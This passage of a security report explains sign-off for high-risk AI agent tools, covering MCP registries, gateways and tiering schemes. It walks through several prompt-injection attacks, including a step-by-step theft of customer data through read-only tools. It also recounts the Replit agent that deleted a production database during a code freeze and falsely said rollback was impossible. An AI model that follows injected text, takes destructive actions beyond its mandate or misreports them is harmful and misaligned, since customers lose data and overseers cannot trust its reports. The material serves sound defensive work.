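# Written justification and security sign-off for high-risk AI agent tools

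## What a high-risk tool is and what sign-off would change

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as one that reads a file, runs code or issues a refund. A high-risk tool is one whose misuse or error could cause serious, widespread or irreversible harm. Sign-off is a recorded decision to permit such a tool, with or without conditions, made by an authorised person other than the requester. Before that decision, the tool's sponsor writes a justification record explaining why the organisation needs the tool and how it will contain the damage if something goes wrong.

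"High-risk" also has a separate legal meaning. The EU AI Act places duties on high-risk AI systems and classifies them mostly by what people use them for, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. A tool is high-risk because of what that single function can do. A recruitment system may therefore be high-risk under the Act even if its only tool reads CVs, and an agent that cleans up a company's servers may not be, even if it has a tool that deletes the production database.

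### From a tool's description to an action

The mechanics are easiest to see in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic introduced it as an open-source framework in November 2024, and by May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), was calling it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. On the agent's side, a client passes messages between the model and the server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tools, a call runs like this:

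1. The client asks the server which tools it has. The server returns a list in which each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which defines the arguments the tool expects. A weather tool's schema might require a location, given as text.
2. The model reads the list together with the user's request, selects a tool and writes out a proposed call: the tool's name plus arguments, such as "New York".
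3. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns a result.
4. The client hands the result to the model, which either answers the user or proposes another call.

The model only produces text, and other software acts on that text by calling the weather service, the mailbox or the database. That software logs in to the target system under some identity, perhaps the user's own account or a service account that several agents share, and that identity's permissions determine what the call can do. The NSA gives the example of an MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service. Users granted its tools blanket access to act on their behalf, so the tools could read and write across both private and public repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy private content into a public repository without the user knowing and without breaking GitHub's permission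 system, because the permissions already allowed it.

The model selects a tool largely based on a description that the tool's author wrote. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies note that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Whatever a tool returns also enters the same context as the user's instructions. An attacker can use both descriptions and results for prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

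### Why the tool list limits the harm

Suppose an assistant's only tool reads its user's calendar. An attacker sends the user a meeting invitation whose notes field contains an instruction to forward the week's appointments to an outside address. The model may well try to follow the instruction, but it has no way to send anything, so the likely worst case is a misleading answer to the user. Now suppose the assistant also has a tool that sends email as the user. If the model follows the instruction, the appointments go to the outside address under the user's name, and no one can retrieve them.

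Better training and filters can make the first mistake, trusting the invitation, less frequent, but the tool list determines how much harm that mistake can do. The list is a sensible place for a security team to intervene because the team can rarely retrain the model, but it can refuse the email tool or allow a version that only saves drafts.

The limit depends on each tool's permissions as well as on which tools are listed. ASD's ACSC and its partners cite a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. They recommend least privilege, which means giving an identity only the access its task requires. The email tool does far more damage when the agent can also read data worth stealing, and the agencies warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. A reviewer who looks at each tool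 alone will therefore miss part of the risk.

Some tools are so broad that listing them hardly limits what an agent can do. A tool that runs shell commands can do whatever its operating-system account can do, so the real limit is the sandbox around it. Bugs have a similar effect. The NSA describes open-source MCP agents in which attackers ran arbitrary commands by passing malformed parameters to simple tools. The list limits harm only to the extent that each tool does what its entry describes and nothing else.

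### Registration, registries and gateways

Registering a tool makes it available for agents to call. This can be as simple as adding a server's address to a configuration file, after which the client fetches whatever tools the server offers. If no other approval is required, agents can call the tool immediately, and the developer who added it may be the only person who has thought about the risk.

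A tool registry is the organisation's list of tools, with their owners, versions, permissions and approval status. The NSA recommends an inventory of all deployed MCP agents and tools, including patch history and known security concerns, chiefly so that teams can respond faster when someone discloses a vulnerability. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend restricting agents to an approved allow list of tools and versions, and regularly verifying that the entries are still secure.

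A list cannot block tool calls by itself, however. That takes a gateway, a checkpoint between agents and tools that can allow, refuse or log each call. The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes a gateway's work somewhat easier. It dropped sessions, so each request travels on its own, and the example request in the announcement carries the tool's name in a header, where a gateway can read it without opening the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The products may lag behind the protocol. In May the NSA judged that security proxies built to understand MCP were still limited and maturing, and advised caution when using them with sensitive data.

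Without sign-off, a tool becomes available to the model as soon as a developer registers it. With sign-off, a developer could still propose a high-risk tool, but the gateway would refuse every call to it until the registry showed that someone else had approved it. The model would be just as easy to manipulate, but the only high-risk tools it could use would be those whose permissions a second person had reviewed.

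### Sign-off and per-call approval

Many agent products already ask a human for permission, but they ask while the agent is running. This per-call approval covers a single action. For example, a box tells the user that the agent wants to send a certain email, and the user clicks "allow" or "deny". The MCP specification recommends to implementers that a human should always be able to deny a call and that applications should show confirmation prompts. According to the project's documentation, quoted by the NSA, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The NSA adds that some implementations do not support codifying such approvals.

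Sign-off and per-call approval each catch errors that the other would miss. Sign-off covers every call the tool will make under the approved terms, so the signatory has to consider the worst of them. The person who clicks "allow" sees the actual arguments of a single call, which the signatory could not have known in advance, but usually has only a few seconds to decide and no basis for judging whether the organisation should have this capability at all.

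Sign-off can also be combined with per-call approval. A company might sign off a refund tool on the condition that any refund above a set amount needs per-call approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that system designers or operators must decide when human approval is necessary and never leave that decision to the agent. They suggest requiring approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. The sign-off decision is a good place to record these checkpoints.

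### What the record contains

The record uses some terms from general risk management. A compensating control is a safeguard that reduces a risk when the preferred safeguard is unavailable. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place, and the risk owner is the named person accountable for it.

| Part of the record | What the sponsor writes |
|---|---|
| Business need | The task that requires the tool |
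| Alternatives considered | Safer ways to do the task, and why they fall short |
| Compensating controls | The safeguards that will reduce the risk |
| Residual risk | What could still go wrong with those safeguards working |
| Risk owner | The person who answers for the residual risk |
| Expiry date | The day on which the approval lapses unless someone renews it |

No standard found so far prescribes this record, and its fields are illustrative. Several of them resemble advice in the six-agency guidance. The agencies advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including eliminating low-value processes, which is close to asking about alternatives. They also ask for risk ownership in policy and for entitlements that last only as long as a task needs. They do not gather these points into one document about one tool.

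### Where official guidance stands

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the closest thing to an official position. Its authors are ASD's ACSC, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced the document on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May, so it is often called May 2026 guidance.

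The agencies say that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never grant it broad or unrestricted access, and extend its autonomy in stages. Until standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also treat agents as IT systems that established cyber security practices, such as least privilege and incident response, should cover. Most of the document describes five groups of risk (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability) and recommends practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents.

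The agencies ask for the approved allow list of tools, and they ask organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. They come closest to asking for a justification in an appendix of prerequisites, where they say organisations should build in only those components that the owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of". In effect, a risk owner accepts a residual risk, but the agencies provide no form for recording that acceptance and don't require anyone other than the requester to agree.

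The "low-risk tasks only" advice is in some tension with signing off high-risk tools, because an organisation that followed it strictly would have few such tools to sign off. But the same agencies write at length about human approval for high-impact actions, which suggests that they expect organisations to go further. Sign-off is most useful to organisations that do, though it should not become a way around the advice, so refusal has to be a real possibility.

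The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has more detailed work under way. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains the method, which is to write overlays. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to a particular technology: its writers select controls, modify them, add guidance for implementers and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for several agents working in concert. The outline that NIST (2026) circulated in January concerns predictive AI, the kind that scores loan applications, and not agents. On 2 December 2026 the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases, with no draft of either. (The title follows an executive order of September 2026 that had federal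 agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".)

Two shorter documents published in October 2026 touch on the subject indirectly. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that these include least-privilege access, network allow lists routed through a monitored gateway, and a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment. The run, evaluation or deployment should start only when leadership is satisfied. This resembles sign-off, but leadership approves the run or deployment as a whole, not each tool in it. On 27 October, three NIST staff and a colleague from MITRE, a US research organisation, published ten design tenets for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10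 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, humans should be involved when the stakes rise, and what an agent has permission to do should be kept separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet.

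## How developers register tools without review

A developer on a customer-support team might want an agent to answer questions about duplicate charges. The agent has to look up payments, so the developer gives it a database tool. This takes five steps, and the Model Context Protocol does not require a second person at any of them.

| Step | What the developer does | What nobody else has to check |
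|---|---|---|
| Write or find the tool | Writes a function, has a coding agent write one, or downloads a published server | Where the code came from and what else it does |
| Describe it | Supplies the name, description and input schema that the model will read | Whether the description matches the code |
| Attach credentials | Gives the server a password, key or token for the payments database | What else those credentials can reach |
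| Register it | Adds the server to the agent's configuration | Whether the agent should have this ability, given the tools it already has |
| Let agents call it | Starts the agent, which fetches the tool list | Whether the tool still does what it did on the first day |

Adding an existing tool can be even quicker than writing one. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute and University of Oxford study of public Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools, gives a typical example in which a single command adds a web-browsing server to a coding agent. The MCP overview warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", so a command like that can also put a stranger's program on the developer's machine. Developers who write their own tools increasingly have an agent write the code. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the MCP servers created in January 2025 and 62%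 of those created in February 2026.

A second reader would find the most to question in a tool's description and credentials. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a tool named "execute_sql", which takes a region and a query. Its schema describes the query only as the SQL to execute. SQL is the language programs use to read and change databases, so the same tool could look up one payment or delete the whole payments table, depending on the permissions of its database login. The tool list does not show those permissions, so a colleague who read it would learn almost nothing about the damage the tool could do.

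A server's list of tools can also change after registration. A server that adds or changes tools should notify any client that has asked for updates, and the client can then fetch the new list. The notification goes to software, not a person, so someone who looked carefully at a server in March could find agents in June calling tools that did not exist in March.

### Three routes into a company

Microsoft's *Define MCP Server and Tool Approval Policy*, a guide for administrators, describes how MCP servers reach an organisation that uses Agent 365, Microsoft's platform for managing agents. Microsoft activates new servers in the platform's catalogue, outside software vendors publish others, and the organisation's own developers build the rest and bring them in through a management server that Microsoft provides. None of these routes requires a security review by default.

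Microsoft says the pre-certified servers in the catalogue it runs have been tested for accuracy, latency and reliability. It does not list security among the tests, so an administrator who took "pre-certified" to mean "safe to connect to the payroll system" would be assuming more than Microsoft claims.

Microsoft proposes a written policy as the remedy. Under this policy, the organisation classifies servers by the data they access, the actions they can perform and whether they call external systems. It decides who evaluates them (the security team, platform engineers or a joint board) and what evidence the reviewer needs, such as the scope of data access, the authentication method and the audit trail. A third-party server also needs a vendor risk assessment, and a custom-built one needs code review and architecture review. Administrators grant permissions to each agent separately and re-evaluate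 servers on a schedule. Microsoft rates the effort as low because the task needs only agreement between teams and no new infrastructure, but that rating doesn't include the work of reviewing servers.

Much of this policy applies to whole servers, but the danger comes from individual tools. Stein's 177,436 tools came from 19,388 servers, an average of about nine per server. A reviewer who approves a server for one harmless lookup tool may also admit eight others that nobody discussed.

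### Why nobody looks

Developers get a working agent sooner if they register its tools quickly, but if a tool leaks customer records, most of the harm falls on the customers, the database's owner and the security team that has to clean up. Even a conscientious developer therefore has less reason to slow down than the organisation as a whole has. The evidence for this is indirect. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a March blog post by the project's maintainers, says that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. MongoDB's *Fighting Tool Sprawl* (2026), which argues for company-wide tool registries, places less blame on developers and describes fragmented tools as the predictable result of asking each team to solve an infrastructure problem alone. Both explanations can be true, because even a developer who wanted a second opinion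 would have nowhere to send the request in a company with no registry and no reviewer.

Developers can't rely on MCP to flag a dangerous tool. The protocol lets a tool carry annotations, which include four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. But the server supplies these hints about its own tools, and the maintainers point out that a server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers.

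According to the maintainers, most clients treat installation itself as the sign that a server is trusted. The developer who installs a server therefore vouches for it, possibly without realizing it. Under the protocol's defaults, a tool with no annotations counts as potentially destructive and open to the outside world, but many servers ship without annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust, and the designers decided to call every annotation a hint. A company can use hints from its own servers to inform its policies, but they are not evidence that a second person has reviewed the tool.

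Accurate labels would still not show the risks that arise when an agent has several tools. The maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a combination that can enable data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The assistant that could read its user's calendar and send email had all three. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. A developer who registered only the calendar server would have seen no sign of this risk. Users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session, and the developer who adds the last missing capability may not know that other teams have already supplied the rest.

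Broad credentials are convenient in a prototype because nothing fails for lack of permission, but if the move to production needs no approval, developers don't have to narrow that access. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies give a hypothetical example. An organisation runs an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and looks up account information. It adds a third-party scheduling component without a thorough privilege review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. Because the agent relies on cached authorisation decisions, the attacker can invoke sensitive account-management functions that should have needed a fresh check for each request. The agent is also poorly isolated from others in the system, so the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

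A review of the scheduling component could have shown that a component for booking appointments did not need account-management functions. Without those functions, the attacker would have gained much less, although the compromise would still have happened. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation evaluates permissions only when it first deploys a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to depend on that agent, and a compromised low-risk tool eventually lets an attacker approve payments.

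Both scenarios are invented, but the access they describe is common enough. Okta, which sells identity software, found in its survey *Global CISO Insights 2026* that 21% of organisations used shared credentials or broad-permission service accounts for agents. Michael Scott, chief information security officer at the data-security company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that excessive permissions are not uncommon, especially when an agent runs on its user's credentials. Neither source shows how much of this access began as a shortcut in a prototype.

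### How common the gap is

The most widely cited figure, 14.4%, is harder to interpret than it first appears. It is usually given as the share of teams with full security approval for their agents. It comes from *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents.

Accounts of the approval figure disagree about what it counts. MongoDB describes it as the share of *teams* with agents past the planning phase that have full security approval, while Shadow AI Watch describes it as the share of *agents* that went live with full security and IT approval. One team may run a dozen agents, so the two shares could differ widely.

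The sample is also unclear. Gravitee (2026), in a press release that does not mention the 14.4%, describes research among 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. Shadow AI Watch reports that Opinion Matters surveyed these 750 people, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain, in December 2025. It calls this a separate survey that supplied the executive-level data, which implies that the 14.4% came from other respondents. Claw Times gives the report's sample as 919 executives and practitioners. None of these accounts establishes how many people the 14.4% is based on or what question they answered.

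The survey's figure covers only agents with full approval, and Shadow AI Watch counts those with partial approval among the remaining 85.6%. MongoDB's conclusion that most deployed agents operate "without any security sign-off" therefore does not follow. The figure also describes agents rather than tools, and a fully approved agent can acquire an unreviewed tool later. Given these limits and the sponsor's commercial interest, the survey is reasonable evidence that many companies deploy agents before their security teams have finished reviewing them, but its percentages are not reliable to a decimal place.

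Other surveys measure things close to missing sign-off:

- In Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report*, from another security vendor, 21% of organisations had a complete, current inventory of their agents and MCP connections, and 79% lacked a governance policy for agent permissions and monitoring.
- The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their environments. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents said that the action needs human approval, and only 11% block it automatically.

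These results make widespread gaps in review likely, because a security team cannot review tools on agents it does not know about. The results do not count tools that went live on the developer's word alone, and no known independent survey does.

Stein's study is independent of the vendors and much larger, but it measures what tools can do, not whether anyone approved them. Stein collected public MCP servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry, covering November 2024 to February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, sorted the tools into three groups: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse data or concepts; and action tools, which directly modify something outside the agent. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

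| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

About 64,000 of the published tools take actions, and developers download these action tools disproportionately. Their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Servers providing such general-purpose tools accounted for 14.3% of published tools but 45.4% of downloads.

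The download figures are only a rough measure of use. Stein could match just 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data, which counts installations rather than calls. The data excludes remotely hosted servers and private copies, and Stein cautions that it may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The study does not cover tools that companies build and keep private.

Not every action tool is high-risk. Most action tools in the study support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though some make financial transactions. A read-only tool can also contribute to risk by supplying the private data in Willison's trifecta. Still, the study is evidence against the assumption that unreviewed tools matter little because agents mostly look things up.

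### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the software that users describe. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He recovered the data manually.

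Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said that this "should never be possible". The agent had direct access to the production database while it was developing the app, because Replit apps at the time used a single database for development and live data. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, so this configuration is better evidence than the agent's statement that it had panicked, which much of the coverage focused on.

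Suppose SaaStr had required someone to review the agent's database tool before the project began. Some natural questions would have been no help.

| Reviewer's question | Honest answer at the time | Would it have exposed the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the tool for? | Building an app for the SaaStr community | No |
| Will you tell the agent what not to touch? | Yes, repeatedly | No, and the answer would have sounded reassuring |
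| Is there a bug in the tool's code? | None that anyone knows of | No, since a tool can carry out a destructive command without any bug |
| Which data can the agent change or delete? | "Only the development database" | Only if the reviewer tested the answer |
| If it deletes something, how do we get it back? | Nobody is sure | No, but it would have sent someone to find the rollback function |

A warning in the prompt is only more input to the model and does not remove any of the agent's permissions. This matters because many sponsors would offer such warnings as a safeguard. SaaStr says it issued eleven warnings in capital letters and the agent kept making unauthorised code changes during the freeze.

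Asking which data the agent could change addresses the fault directly, but a sponsor would have answered incorrectly in good faith. SaaStr writes that it never thought the preview and development databases would be "the same single database". A sponsor would therefore have written "development only" on the form, and a reviewer who took that at face value would have signed. To catch the error, someone had to test it, for instance by changing a dummy record in development and looking for it in the live app. Replit's documentation now describes a similar check, in which users compare the newest rows in the production database with what the live app shows.

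The right question for a reviewer is easier to pick in hindsight, and a small company's experiment might never have reached a reviewer. It would have been more useful for Replit to review its agent before giving it write access to the live data of every customer who used the default set-up. Within 72 hours, Masad had announced that the platform would separate development and production databases automatically and restrict the agent to the development one by default, which would protect customers who never ask for sign-off. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads production data through a read-only copy.

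### The developers' case

Developers can reasonably object that sign-off from a central security team may add little except delay. The developers know what the tool does, why their team needs it and which inputs break it, and a colleague has often reviewed the code already. The security reviewer may be reading a form about a system they have never used.

Some security people concede part of the point. Scott says he can assess risk and put controls in place but may not know whether a particular dataset suits a particular business task, while the data's owners often do. He is talking about data owners rather than developers, but in both cases the person with authority to refuse may be badly placed to judge. Immuta still requires agents to pass a review before employees can publish them, and it also reviews new integrations.

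Code review examines only code, but several of the failures above lay in configuration, such as a shared database or an over-powerful service account. A reviewer can read every line of a tool without learning what its login can access. A downloaded server may skip the team's code review because nobody on the team wrote it. Microsoft asks for code review of custom-built servers in addition to its standard checks of data access, authentication and audit trail, which suggests that it does not consider code review a substitute for those checks. The claim that developers know their tools best is also weaker when a coding agent wrote most of the tool, which may now be true of many new servers.

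The developers' better argument is for sandboxing. A sandbox that blocks outbound traffic works even if the reviewer was careless, and MCP's maintainers agree that hard guarantees belong in controls of that kind. But whoever configures a sandbox can misjudge the settings, just as SaaStr misjudged its database. A second person is most useful for checking what the developer cannot easily see from inside the project: what the credentials give access to, which other tools the agent can use, and who would bear the loss. A reviewer who only rereads the developer's description of the tool will add little, as developers fear.

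## Deciding which tools need a written justification

A company whose agents can call several hundred tools cannot check each one thoroughly enough to expose a problem like SaaStr's shared database, so it has to sort them into tiers. Some tools go live at once, some get a brief review, and the rest wait until a sponsor has written a justification record. The sorting has to be quick because every tool goes through it, and it happens before anyone has studied the tools closely, so some will end up in the wrong tier.

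### The criteria

| Criterion | Question about the tool | Answer that points to a higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Data reached | What can its login read? | Customer records, source code, staff email |
| Power to change state | What can it create, alter or delete? | Live records or settings |
| Reversibility | Who can undo a bad call, and how? | Nobody, or nobody has tried |
| Outside communication | Can anything leave the organisation? | Yes, to destinations the agent chooses |
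| Code execution | Can the agent supply code or commands? | Yes, outside a sealed sandbox |
| Credentials held | What else does its password or token open? | Systems the tool never needs |
| People or systems affected | How far could one bad call spread? | Every customer, instead of the one who asked |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, provides one way to combine the answers. It defines an agent's maximum completed effect as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. For an agent with an email tool, that outcome is an unsent draft if the tool only saves drafts, but a message in a stranger's inbox if it can also send them.

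Reversibility is easy to misjudge for tools that only read, because they change nothing but can still lead to a disclosure. OpenAI points out that a disclosure cannot always be undone. In its example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out restricts what the agent can send, but it has already read the records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted path.

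The criteria apply to each action separately, because searching a ticket system, changing its records and administering it carry different risks. Some risk factors also depend on the agent. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* reports that the risk factors in Singapore's framework include level of autonomy and task complexity, as well as sensitive data and reversibility. The same tool can therefore belong in different tiers for different agents.

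### GovTech's capabilities

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, starts from capabilities, the actions an agentic system can carry out by itself. Khoo, Foo and Lee list thirteen in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), including code execution, business transactions, internet and search access, and file and data management. They prefer capabilities to tools because many tools do the same job (they name four interchangeable search services) and a single GitHub server can do many jobs. Rules for each tool would be too granular and soon go out of date.

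Developers declare their system's capabilities on a simple form, and a central team validates and audits the answers. Each capability adds risks from a shared register to those that come from the system's components and design. The organisation scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood. A risk needs controls if it reaches the organisation's minimum score on both scales. GovTech's *Controls for agentic systems* grades those controls by how binding they are. Nobody may waive a Level 0 control, teams may adapt a Level 1 control, and Level 2 controls are good practice for high-risk systems.

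Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems. "Researcher" searches the web and writes reports. Of its 38 applicable risks, 10 meet the minimums of three for impact and four for likelihood, and these have 17 associated controls. "Vibe Coder" builds web apps for people who cannot program and deploys them to a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. Of its 48 applicable risks, 25 remain, partly because its owner is more cautious and sets the likelihood minimum at three.

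The method produces a list of risks and controls for a system, so an organisation would still have to decide which results call for a written justification. It can also go wrong in several ways:

- File and data management covers reading, querying, modifying and organising data. A tool that looks up one payment falls under the same capability as a tool that can overwrite the payments table.
- If a risk has to reach both minimums, as the examples imply, Researcher's owner would drop one that scored five for impact and three for likelihood. Rare catastrophes are a large part of what a justification record is for.
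- The scores depend on facts that the team may have wrong. Vibe Coder's risk of deleting database tables gets three for impact, exactly the minimum, because the app never leaves staging. SaaStr held a similar belief about its own database.

The mapping from capabilities to risks needs checking too. Three of the ten risk numbers for Researcher correspond to capabilities that Researcher does not have, according to the paper's own register. This is probably a numbering error, but a form-driven process would repeat such an error for every system. Khoo and colleagues say that the framework has not yet been evaluated empirically, and they leave harm from interacting capabilities to the residual risk assessment.

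### ToolGuardian's four outcomes

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) relies less on what developers declare and more on what the tool does. Its system reduces the evidence about a tool to short facts, such as "has network access", and applies written rules to them. One sample rule denies any tool that combines shell execution with network access. The system can reject a tool, admit it with restrictions, admit it with a warning, or admit it fully.

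They tested it on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools. The variants kept the original functions and descriptions but had hidden behaviour, such as copying database records to a remote server. The researchers added evidence in four steps. The results below are for their main version, which uses a logic-programming language.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) | Accuracy |
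|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Plus a log of the tool's requests to the operating system | 5 | 0 | 81% |
| Plus trial runs against mock services | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| Plus analysis of the source code | 7 | 2 | 81% |

With descriptions alone, the system did no better than chance. Watching the tools run removed every false rejection. The choice of judge mattered less. A hand-written scoring program and a language model given the same facts both matched the main version's 88% at the third step. The difference between 88% and 81% is a single tool, so the sample is too small to show that source analysis makes the results worse.

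The main version never fully admitted a harmless tool, which is the more awkward result for tiering. After the trial runs, it admitted all eight harmless tools, including a weather lookup and a PDF converter, only with restrictions, and it let two malicious tools through with a restriction or a warning. A label that covers both the weather lookup and possibly a tool that steals data gives a reviewer little help in deciding which tools to examine.

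When the system was also given source code, it rejected a harmless terminal controller because the tool could run processes, execute code and capture the screen. Ravindran and Deochake count this as an error, although a cautious organisation might defend the rejection. Their benchmark measures whether a tool is malicious, but a justification record must also cover non-malicious tools that can do a great deal of damage.

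### Observe, propose and act

The simplest scheme comes from infrastructure work. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) covers agents that diagnose and repair clusters managed by Kubernetes, which is software that runs programs across a group of machines. The paper sorts the agents' tools into three tiers by what they do, then adds a row for destructive actions to its table of how much freedom the agent gets in each environment.

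| Tier | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read logs or settings | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose: draft a change or a trial plan | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a human merges the change |
| Act: change the system directly | Automatic | Notify someone | Approval |
| Destructive: delete | Approval | Approval | Denied |

In the table, "approval" means approving each call a running agent makes, not admitting a tool to a registry. The table's inputs, the type of action and the environment, could still determine who has to write a justification. The scheme's most useful idea is the "propose" tier. Podala Narasimha recommends offering a "propose" version of every "act" tool, so that most repairs arrive as drafts that someone can read and reverse.

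The weak point is the "observe" tier, because its tools run automatically everywhere. In one of his attack scenarios, an attacker writes an instruction into a log so that any agent reading it will free capacity by scaling the checkout service down to zero. The agent reads that log through an "observe" tool. His design relies on other layers to stop the attack, so an organisation that copied only the tiers would not have that protection. The tier also doesn't account for how sensitive the data is, which he again handles elsewhere.

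An action's type can also mislead. A tool that changes how many copies of a service are running is an ordinary "act" tool when the number is five, but it causes an outage when the number is zero. Podala Narasimha therefore also wants limits on arguments. The lenient development column is safe only if the tool is confined to development. He reports no measurements of how well any of this works.

### How modest tools add up to a theft

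All of these schemes can give a tool a reasonable rating and still miss what it makes possible next to others. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this directly. Until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
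- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, a human must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them. The rule resembles Willison's trifecta but is broader, because its last property includes changing things as well as sending data out.

Consider an invented customer-support agent with three tools. A ticket reader returns the text of customers' emails. A customer lookup returns the name, address and recent orders for any account number. A page fetcher downloads web pages so that the agent can check couriers' delivery notices. No tool can edit a record, send an email or run code, and all three would count as "observe" tools. The theft goes like this:

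1. The attacker sends a complaint about a late parcel. Further down, the email tells the agent to look up six account numbers and check each delivery on a certain website, adding the customer's details to the end of the web address.
2. The agent reads the ticket and calls the lookup tool six times. Its login permits every call.
3. The agent asks the fetcher for six pages whose addresses now contain customers' names and home addresses.
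4. The attacker's server records each address it receives and returns a page saying that the parcel is on its way.

The data left the company inside requests to read a web page. Three developers could have honestly described their tools as read-only, and three reviewers who each looked at one tool might have agreed. Meta's design for a travel assistant would block this path because the assistant may open only addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has constructed itself. Restricting the lookup to the ticket author's account would also help, since the attacker would get back only their own details.

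Ravindran and Deochake have some experimental evidence on combinations of tools. In one of their cases, a tool that reads a database and a tool that updates GitHub projects are each admissible, and each call fits its task. Their system blocks the sequence because database records could flow into an outside service. They also tested twelve single-call scenarios and eight multi-step ones. The complete rules gave the correct result in all twenty, but this is weak evidence because the researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together. A more informative test removed the rules about combinations from the hand-written program, which then still gave the correct result in all twelve single-call scenarios but in only four of the eight multi-step ones.

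The Rule of Two is not enough on its own either. An agent that can reach a live database and delete its tables, but never reads untrusted text, satisfies the rule and can still destroy the data by mistake. Nothing in the accounts of the Replit deletion suggests that an attacker was involved. Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

### A short decision procedure

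The procedure below is a synthesis of the criteria and schemes above. No source prescribes it, and it is untested in practice.

The person sorting the tool starts with the most damaging use its permissions allow, regardless of its name or description. A limit counts only if something other than the model enforces it and someone has checked that it works. If nobody knows the answer to a question about the tool, the person sorting it treats the answer as yes.

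1. **Can the tool cause serious harm by itself?** It can if it runs arbitrary commands with access to anything valuable, moves money, makes commitments or sends messages to outsiders in the organisation's name, changes permissions, or deletes live data that nobody has shown they can restore. If so, it needs a full justification.
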